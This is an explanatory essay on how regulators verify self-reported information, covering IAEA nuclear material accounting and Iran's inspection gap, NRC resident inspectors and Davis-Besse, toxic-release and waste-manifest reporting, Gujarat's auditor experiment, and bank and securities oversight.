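The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded" (IAEA, 2022). This amount allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from the critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

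| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to turn it into bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from a pure compound, 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The quantities set how large a loss inspectors should be able to detect, and the times set how often they should look. An advisory group proposed the original figures in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

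### The material balance

For each area, the accounts lead to one number:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 390 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. But every term in the formula is a measurement, and the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when a plant of this kind closes its balance:

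8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

Inspectors can therefore learn almost nothing from the missing 10 kg. The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant that had diverted nothing would still show a discrepancy of more than 80 kg in about one year in three.

If inspectors accepted a false alarm in 5% of honest years, they would investigate only apparent losses above about 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take roughly 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting the loss from the material balance alone.

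Marvin Miller of MIT argued in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. The goals were only guidelines, but Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by them.

Discrepancies of this size do occur. At Sellafield, a British reprocessing site, the yearly plutonium figures between 1982 and 1989 ranged from an apparent loss of 1.5 kg to an apparent gain of 9.1 kg, according to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament. The gain came from measurement or accounting errors, since nobody had created plutonium. An error that large could have hidden a real loss of 8 kg and still left a small surplus in the accounts.

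In 2005 Sellafield reported nearly 30 kg (66 pounds) of plutonium unaccounted for. The authorities blamed accounting and saw no evidence of a real loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. A Japanese plant couldn't account for 206 kg, about 3% of the plutonium it should have produced since 1977, according to OODA Loop's *Japan 'loses' 206kg of plutonium*. Such explanations may well be right, but a material balance can't confirm them.

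### Frequent balances, seals and cameras

One remedy is to close the balance more often. The plant in the example handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1% error is only 6.7 kg. With the same 5% rate of false alarms, inspectors would have about a one-in-three chance of noticing if 8 kg were stolen in a single month. They would also have to investigate more innocent discrepancies, because an honest plant would cause at least one false alarm in almost half of all years.

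A thief could also take material slowly, at 0.67 kg a month, or about 8 kg a year. Random measurement errors partly cancel and would add up to about 23 kg over the year. But a badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error every month, so the total error can grow toward 80 kg. Some large plants use near-real-time accounting, in which the operator keeps a running record and gives it to the agency. The operator has to estimate the material inside a machine when nobody can measure it.

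Seals and cameras let the agency keep relying on earlier measurements of plutonium. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. After inspectors measure a container, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it since. Cameras record what moves while the inspectors are away. A thief would have to hide the loss in the accounts and also get the material past the cameras.

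The IAEA's glossary lists several ways an operator could hide the diversion of nuclear material, including falsifying shipping records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check seals, records and the material itself, since each check can reveal deception that the others miss.

### Iraq's undeclared program

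Iraq belonged to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material where it should have been. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a secret weapons program that had tried several ways of enriching uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not visited.

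Better measurements would not have revealed this program, because Iraq had left it out of the accounts. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to cheat with declared material by extracting highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting, but the war interrupted the work.

In 1993 the agency started a reform called Programme 93+2. Inspectors had mostly verified that a country's declaration was correct, and the agency now wanted to verify that it was complete as well. Some changes needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each country can choose to adopt. It gives the agency:

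- declarations about uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium
- access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice
- the right to take environmental samples there, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work

A country with the protocol in force can also receive fewer routine inspections. The agency can reduce some of them if it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity and concludes that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first reached such a conclusion in 1999. The conclusion rests on inspectors having found nothing suspicious, so its reliability depends on how widely they could look.

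### Iran and the loss of access

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily for some years but stopped in February 2021. The table, based on the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), shows how much the agency has lost since then.

| What inspectors can no longer check | Since |
|---|---|
| Workshops that make and test centrifuges | February 2021 |
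| Other places covered by the Additional Protocol | February 2021 |
| Facilities that Israel and the United States bombed | June 2025 |
| Undamaged facilities other than the Bushehr power plant | February 2026 |

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's 35-country board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites before they could. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

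Inspectors later returned to many of the undamaged sites, as the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that November (IAEA, 2025). The next day, after the board passed another resolution, Iran canceled the agreement that allowed those visits. When the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, the agency stopped all inspections in Iran, and it has since inspected only Bushehr.

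The greatest worry is a stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. At 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than 10 significant quantities. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026, nobody from the agency had seen it for 17 months.

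Satellite pictures are a poor substitute. The agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but the pictures don't show what the vehicles carry. The new enrichment plant is even harder to monitor. In a confidential report on November 13, the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is somewhere in the same tunnels.

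Iran told the agency that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack. Iran also worried that information about its program could leak. Its ambassador had argued in September that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Western governments replied that no technical obstacle prevented inspections (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

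Iran's fear of giving its enemies a list of targets is understandable. A country with nothing to hide might share it, so Iran's silence does not prove that it has diverted the uranium. But the fear is a weaker excuse for keeping inspectors out of undamaged facilities whose locations are already public.

The agency cannot force a country to admit its inspectors. On September 9, 2026, its board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral since 2006, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The board had delayed the referral for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate, according to a joint Western statement in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The 2006 referral led to sanctions, but this one probably won't, because Russia and China opposed it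 and can veto any penalty.

Renewed access would not immediately make up for the gap in monitoring. If inspectors returned and found only 400 kg, Iran could say that the bombing had buried or scattered the rest. The inspectors would have trouble proving otherwise without continuous records from the months they missed.

### Resident inspectors at American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has much easier access, because a company needs its license to operate a reactor. The NRC began stationing inspectors permanently at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It has normally assigned at least two resident inspectors to each site.

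Inspectors stationed at a nuclear plant work for the government but have an office there, and can go almost anywhere that regular employees can. Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors watch the control room, attend daily meetings, observe equipment tests and read the internal reports in which workers record problems. The NRC limits how long they can stay at one plant, normally to seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they oversee. Specialists from regional offices also visit to inspect things such as radiation protection and welds.

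Even so, a few inspectors can check only a sample of what hundreds of employees do. Heat and radiation also keep inspectors away from some equipment while the reactor runs. The NRC relies on the company to find and report many of its own problems.

### From a phone call to a written report

The company first has to telephone the NRC's operations center, which has staff at all hours. The deadline depends on the event.

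| Deadline | Examples of what a plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The company declares an emergency |
| 4 hours | The reactor shuts down automatically in an unplanned event, or the license requires operators to start shutting it down |
| 8 hours | The plant finds serious damage to a main safety barrier, or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working |
| 60 days | A written report on most significant events |

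The phone call can be short, since operators may still be dealing with the problem. The written report must describe the event in enough detail for an expert who doesn't know the plant to follow it. It also covers the cause, possible consequences, repairs and any similar past events at the plant. The NRC publishes the phone notifications, usually within days, and the written reports, apart from sensitive security details.

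Other plants can then look for the same fault. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The operators there, who had never heard about the Ohio event, made the same mistake for much longer, which let part of the core melt. After the accident, the industry and the NRC built better systems for sharing such experience.

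In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor oversight. Some of these deadlines and inspection practices may therefore change.

### Protection for nuclear workers

Congress passed legal protection for nuclear whistleblowers in 1978. The protection covers contractors' staff as well as the operator's employees. Workers can raise a safety concern with their employer, the NRC or Congress, and can refuse to take part in a practice that breaks nuclear safety law.

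A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement, back pay and damages. The worker and the employer each have to prove the same things as under SB 53. If the department takes longer than a year to decide, the worker can go to federal court.

The NRC cannot award lost pay to a worker who suffers retaliation, but it can fine the company or act against its license. This gives the company a reason not to retaliate even if it can settle with the worker. NRC rules also prohibit settlements and employment contracts that would discourage someone from bringing a safety concern to the agency.

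Workers have still suffered for speaking up. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, an engineer named George Galatis objected in the early 1990s to how the company moved used fuel into a storage pool. He described years of resistance and harassment, and his case reached the cover of *Time* magazine in 1996. Later that year the NRC ordered the company to hire an independent group to oversee how it treated employees' concerns. All three reactors were shut down by then, and one never restarted. The law protecting workers who raised concerns had existed for nearly two decades, but many at the plant did not trust management enough to rely on it.

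### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack for years, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the coolant there, and it was designed to resist corrosion, not pressure.

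If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. The plant had emergency systems for such a leak, but the NRC later estimated that the chance of core damage during the year before the discovery had been 6 in 1,000, which is very high for a reactor.

Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout, and there had been many clues. Boric acid kept coating the coolers that circulate air around the reactor. Rust-colored particles clogged the filters of a radiation monitor, which staff eventually had to change every day or two instead of about once a month. During a refueling shutdown in 2000, employees photographed red-brown deposits flowing from openings around the lid, and the photograph went into an internal report.

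The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the inspectors knew of several of these signs but did not recognize what they meant. They had too little training on boric acid corrosion and tended to see the deposits as a maintenance nuisance. The plant also had only one resident inspector for about a year in the late 1990s. Its record looked good, so the regional office gave more attention to plants with obvious problems.

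The reporting deadlines did not help, because they start when a company discovers a reportable event. Davis-Besse's unexplained coolant leakage had risen but stayed well below the one gallon per minute that its license allowed. Staff treated each symptom separately, and none prompted them to notify the regulator.

The NRC had a last chance in 2001, when another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles and the agency asked the reactors at greatest risk to inspect theirs by December 31. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's next refueling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002. The agency's inspector general found that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced the decision, though the NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion.

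The staff had also relied on false assurances from FirstEnergy that earlier inspections of the lid were more thorough than they were. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. It also paid a $5.45 million NRC fine, the largest the agency had ever proposed. Juries convicted two former employees of concealing the lid's condition.

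Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years while the company replaced the lid and many of its managers. In 2003 the NRC ordered plants with similar reactors to inspect the bare metal of their lids and test the nozzles for cracks, on a schedule that depended on the risk. The agency also adopted nearly all of the about 50 recommendations made by an NRC task force. It trained inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion, told them to follow small changes in leakage even when it was below the legal limit, and began tracking vacancies among resident inspectors. It also required inspectors to look twice a year for patterns across a plant's internal problem reports.

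The Government Accountability Office wanted the NRC to find better ways to spot a company that was starting to put production ahead of safety, and to have clearer guidance on when to order a shutdown. In 2006 the NRC added safety culture, the importance managers and staff actually give to safety, to its routine assessments of every plant.

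## Toxic chemicals and waste: public inventories, shipment tracking and reports of bad news

The NRC can station inspectors at every American nuclear plant because there are only a few dozen sites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees toxic chemicals at many thousands of factories, so it relies far more on what companies report about themselves. The public Toxics Release Inventory lists how much of each chemical a plant releases. Each load of hazardous waste is tracked with a form called a manifest, and a clause in the Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to report evidence that a chemical is dangerous.

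### Bhopal and the inventory

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas. Thousands of people died that night and, according to EPA, thousands more died later from exposure. A similar plant in West Virginia had a serious leak the next year. Americans living near a chemical plant usually couldn't find out what it released, and EPA had no national record either. In 1986 Congress passed a law on emergency planning that also required manufacturers to report their toxic releases every year. EPA published the first figures in June 1989.

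A plant with at least 10 full-time employees has to report on a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. It reports what it released into the air, water and ground, and what it sent elsewhere for disposal or recycling. The list began with about 300 chemicals and has since more than doubled. The inventory now also covers mines, power stations and some other industries. In December 2021 EPA used its power to add individual plants for the first time, extending the reporting requirement to 29 sterilization plants that use ethylene oxide.

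The inventory doesn't limit pollution, so a plant that reports releasing a million pounds may be obeying every law that applies to it. Most plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and EPA audits only a small number of the reports each year.

Executives could learn something new about their own company even from an estimate. Monsanto's chief executive, Richard Mahoney, saw the company's totals before the public did, and promised in 1988 to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992.

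Publishing emissions data can reveal a company's production process as well as embarrass it. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) described a company official who tried to spy on his own employer using only public data on emissions and permits. He worked out its production process to within a few percentage points. EPA could take up to 18 months to release the data, so the public got rather stale information.

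### What investors did with the figures

Because everyone saw the first figures at the same time, economists could test whether investors cared about them. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price on the day of the news with what the wider market would have predicted:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market that day

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures were first published. For a company worth $2 billion, that would be about 0.2%. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that reported large toxic releases.

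Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. This could be because investors punished polluters and managers responded. But investors may instead have marked down the companies they expected to face new rules or large cleanup bills, and those companies would have had to cut their emissions anyway.

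Cohen, who co-wrote the study, later acknowledged that nobody fully understood the mechanism. Several studies of chemical spills and prosecutions suggested that share prices fell by roughly the expected cost of fines and repairs, with no further drop for a damaged reputation. Local pressure may have mattered too. Cohen cited a comparison of states that found larger reductions in those with more members of environmental groups. House prices offer less support for this explanation, since even large declines in reported releases raised them by at most half a percent.

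### A 45% fall, on paper

Reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995, and EPA has called the program tremendously successful. Some of the fall may be due to the reporting thresholds. Suppose a factory uses 11,000 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 6,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 5,400. Its releases have fallen by a tenth, but its use is now below the threshold, so it no longer has to report the solvent and the inventory shows a drop from 6,000 pounds to zero.

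The national data can't show how often plants stop reporting a chemical they still use, because plants report only what they release. Massachusetts also makes plants report how much they use, and its form has an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used these data to estimate the size of the problem. According to an earlier draft, printed in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), there were 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a plant stopped reporting a chemical. About a third of the plants explained why, and two-thirds of those said they still used the chemical but had dropped below the reporting threshold.

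Bennear used these answers to predict the reason in the remaining cases, then calculated the decline in total releases under different assumptions about what the plants did once they no longer had to report.

| What plants released after dropping below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.9% |
| A little less each year, like plants that still reported | 36.4% |
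| As much as in their last report, every year | 30.9% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 23 percentage points, so up to about 40% of the reported decline may not have happened. This worst case is probably too pessimistic. Plants released an average of more than 16,000 pounds of a chemical in the year before they stopped reporting it, and a plant that uses less than 10,000 pounds can't keep releasing that much. When Bennear counted only the plants that had said they were below the threshold, the share fell to about 15%.

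The thresholds distort comparisons between plants more. When Bennear sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, up to 45% of them could be in the wrong group. The errors were worse among the plants that looked cleanest, which makes it harder to identify and reward good performers.

A plant can also report the wrong number. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions in the inventory with readings from EPA's pollution monitors. Companies reported large drops in emissions, but the monitor readings did not always fall by a similar amount. Because a monitor picks up pollution from every nearby source, a mismatch doesn't show which plant's figures were wrong, or whether any were.

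Their second test looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many sets of measurements that vary widely, small first digits are more common than large ones, a pattern known as Benford's law:

share of numbers that begin with digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent or guess numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. For lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, the monitor readings followed the expected pattern but the companies' reports did not. De Marchi and Hamilton took this as a sign that plants were reporting inaccurate estimates of these two chemicals. Crude rounding can also distort first digits, so the mismatch doesn't prove that plants lied. Lead reports later became more accurate, according to *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and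 colleagues, 2014).

Releases probably fell a good deal. Even under Bennear's harshest assumption, on-site releases from Massachusetts plants fell by 43% between 1990 and 1999. It is much harder to tell how much publication contributed to the decline. Every large manufacturer in the country had to start reporting at about the same time, so researchers have no similar group of non-reporting plants for comparison, and no earlier record to show whether releases were already falling.

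Ordinary regulation was also getting stricter. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* found strong evidence that toxic releases from oil refineries fell largely as a byproduct of traditional rules on other pollutants. Disclosure may have helped, but it was not the sole cause. In a survey of plants in the early 1990s, managers' two most common reasons for cutting releases were complying with regulations and protecting employees' health.

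The pounds a company reports can also fall without the danger falling. The inventory adds up chemicals of very different toxicity, so a company can lower its total by switching to a smaller amount of a more toxic chemical. It can also switch to a chemical that isn't on the list, or sell the most polluting part of its business to a supplier.

National totals can hide local changes as well. In 2006 EPA let more plants use a short form that left out the amounts they released. The agency estimated that this would affect less than 1% of the pounds reported nationwide. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) objected that the national figure hid the effect on individual communities, where one plant's report might be most of the information residents had about toxic releases. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

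### Following one load of waste

The hazardous-waste manifest depends less on any one company's honesty, because at least two companies have to sign for the same load. It grew out of a 1976 waste law. When the law passed, a factory could pay a driver to take away its drums of waste and never learn where they went.

Suppose a metal-plating shop in Ohio has 40 drums of cyanide waste to send to a treatment plant in Indiana. The shop fills in a manifest with the type of waste, the number of drums, the total weight, and the names of the trucking company and the treatment plant. The shop's manager signs it. On March 3 the driver checks the load, signs and dates the form, and leaves a copy with the shop. The remaining copies travel with the truck.

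Staff at the treatment plant count the drums and compare them with the form. If everything matches, they sign, give the driver a copy and return a signed copy to the shop. The shop now has one document showing that 40 drums left and another showing that 40 arrived.

Under the deadlines that applied for decades, a large producer of waste, such as this shop, had to call the trucking company or the treatment plant if the signed copy hadn't come back within 35 days, in this case by April 7. If the copy still hadn't arrived after 45 days, on April 17, the shop had to send the regulator an exception report with a copy of the manifest and an account of its efforts to find the waste.

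| What goes wrong | How it comes to light |
|---|---|
| The driver dumps the whole load | The shop never gets a signed copy |
| One drum disappears on the way | The treatment plant counts 39 drums, but the form lists 40 |
| The drums hold a different waste | The treatment plant inspects or tests the contents |
| The driver forges the treatment plant's signature | The treatment plant has no record of the load |

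A difference of even one drum counts as a significant discrepancy. For bulk waste, such as a tanker of liquid, the limit is a 10% difference in weight. The treatment plant has to try to resolve the discrepancy with the shop or the trucking company, and report it to the regulator if it can't. It also has to report most hazardous waste that arrives without a manifest.

The shop has a financial reason to chase a missing receipt for its waste. Under the Superfund law of 1980, a company may have to pay to clean up a site where its waste ended up, even if someone else dumped it there.

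For most of the system's history, EPA did not collect the completed forms, and forgery could go unnoticed because nobody compared the shop's copy with the treatment plant's. Since 2018, the plant has had to send the final version to a national electronic database. If a receipt is forged, the shop or an inspector can now see that the database has no matching record.

The manifest reveals much less if the companies at both ends collude. It also doesn't help with waste that never gets a form, perhaps because the shop pours it down a drain or labels it as ordinary rubbish. Regulators have to look for that waste in other ways, such as comparing how much cyanide the shop buys with how much it sends away.

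### Substantial risk

The inventory and the manifest track quantities of known chemicals, while Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, also from 1976, covers new information about chemical risks. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless it knows EPA already has that information. EPA's guidance first interpreted "immediately" as 15 working days and later as 30 calendar days.

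A company must report a substantial chemical risk to EPA even if it has no proof of harm and EPA hasn't asked. But the company decides whether the risk is substantial, and if it decides wrongly, probably nobody outside will know.

By the early 1990s, EPA suspected that companies had been withholding many studies. In 1991 it offered an amnesty, the Compliance Audit Program. A company that searched its files and handed over old studies would pay a fixed penalty for each one it should have reported, up to a total of $1 million. More than 100 companies signed up and sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports that EPA had not previously received.

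Some of these were probably not violations. A company that had reached the $1 million cap could submit more studies without paying more, so its lawyers had good reason to include doubtful ones. But even if only one in ten was a clear violation, companies had failed to report about a thousand pieces of evidence of substantial risk over some 14 years, and EPA had detected few of them on its own.

### DuPont and PFOA

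Some findings also went unreported despite the amnesty. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported that PFOA appeared to cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont tested the blood of pregnant employees and found that the chemical had passed from at least one of them to her fetus. By the mid-1980s the company had also found PFOA in tap water near the plant. It did not report either finding to EPA.

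EPA learned of them 20 years later through a lawsuit. Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained DuPont's internal documents through the case and sent many of them to EPA in March 2001.

EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in 2004. DuPont argued that it had no duty to report the findings because they showed only that people had been exposed to PFOA, not that it had harmed them. The argument had some merit, since almost any chemical can turn up in blood at some level. But DuPont had ordered the blood tests because of a warning about birth defects, and a sign that PFOA could reach a human fetus made that warning more serious. The law required companies to report information that reasonably supported a conclusion, even if it fell short of proof, so DuPont should have let EPA judge.

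DuPont settled the case in December 2005, before any ruling. It agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The fine was the largest civil administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained, but it was well under a tenth of one percent of DuPont's sales that year.

A separate settlement with people who lived near the plant funded a panel of epidemiologists, who studied tens of thousands of residents. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. If EPA had received a report in 1981, it could have ordered such research two decades earlier, though nobody can know whether it would have.

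### Paying the auditor in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could work for the same factory for only three years in a row and could lose its license for false reports. But a factory could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the pollution readings, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

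In 2009 the state's pollution regulator let a group of economists test a different arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 plants, most of them textile factories, into two groups at random. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
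- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900. Plants in the usual system paid about $480 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more, from $700 for the least accurate to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

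Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the usual system, so the researchers could compare how honest auditors were in the two groups. The top two rows of the table count readings of particulates, a kind of air pollution, that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
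| Colleges' particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors in the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that were below the limit but not so low that they would attract attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported higher pollution at plants that weren't their customers, so the improvement can't have come just from better auditors joining the new system. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table shows.

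Plants responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The way the regulator punished violations explains this fairly well, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator closed plants, cut off their electricity or threatened to close them in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

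Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. The bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began. The other parts probably depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee but no rechecks could keep the money and skip the readings. An auditor who faced rechecks but still needed the plant's business would have a reason to stay lenient.

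The test lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might start colluding with the auditors. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, and the new system didn't make plants more likely to submit one. The researchers tentatively estimated that the system cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaner equipment, and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

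## Financial regulation: filings, bank examiners and paid tips

Publicly traded American companies pay their own auditors, much as the factories in Gujarat did, but financial regulators don't have to depend on those auditors. Bank examiners read confidential records, and at the largest banks they work on site. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also pays people who report violations of securities law.

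### What listed companies publish

Congress created the system of public filings after the stock market crash of 1929. A listed company can be risky or badly managed, but it has to tell investors about it. For decades, listed companies have filed a long annual report, with accounts audited by an outside firm, and shorter quarterly reports. Between reports, a company has four business days to announce certain major events, such as a bankruptcy, a new chief executive or the departure of its auditor. Anyone can read the filings online for free.

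The law requires SEC staff to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, though they don't check every figure. They publish their questions and the company's answers some weeks after they finish.

The system failed at Enron, an energy company that hid debts in partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. The act also created a board to inspect audit firms and gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers.

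The chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify that they have read each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they have told the auditor about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls. An executive who willfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. This makes it harder for executives to blame their accountants and gives them a good reason to ask questions before they sign.

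An accurate filing can still fail to alert people. Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology start-ups, had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Its annual report, filed on February 24, 2023, showed that the bonds it planned to keep until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than the value in its accounts. Its parent company's equity, the amount left for shareholders after debts, was about $16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave the loss out of its equity because it didn't plan to sell the bonds. The auditor, KPMG, approved the accounts, and the bank failed two weeks after the filing.

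### What bank examiners can see

A bank can collapse within days if its depositors lose confidence, and the government insures many of the deposits. Regulators therefore want to know more than a bank tells its investors. Their examiners can read loan files, board papers and internal risk reports.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, assigns a dedicated team to each bank it supervises with at least $100 billion in assets. Between formal examinations, the team meets managers and reads the bank's internal reports, in some cases every week. The Federal Reserve also examines several large banks on the same subject at once, which makes it easier to notice when one is doing something unusual.

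Examiners rate every bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when depositors want it) and sensitivity to market risk. They also send the bank written findings. In a once-confidential letter to Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve (2023) explained that managers have a reasonable time to fix a "matter requiring attention", while a "matter requiring immediate attention" is more urgent.

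Banks are not allowed to publish examiners' ratings or findings. Secrecy makes it easier for managers to be frank, and it keeps a bad rating from starting a run on the bank. But depositors and investors then can't respond to the findings, so nothing may change unless the examiners insist.

### When the supervisors quit

The effect of bank examination is hard to measure because regulators pay more attention to risky banks, so a simple comparison could make examiners look harmful. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a case in which a large group of lenders lost most of their supervisors for a reason unrelated to the lenders' riskiness.

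In 1983 regional offices supervised US savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. The office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved that September from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. The supervision division had 48 employees, and 37 of them resigned instead of moving. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's 2018 draft, only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 associations, examinations per association fell by 28%, and many examinations lasted part of a day instead of several days. Supervision took about two years to return to normal, according to the same draft.

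The rules for federally chartered associations stayed the same everywhere, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare associations in the five states with those elsewhere, before and after the move.

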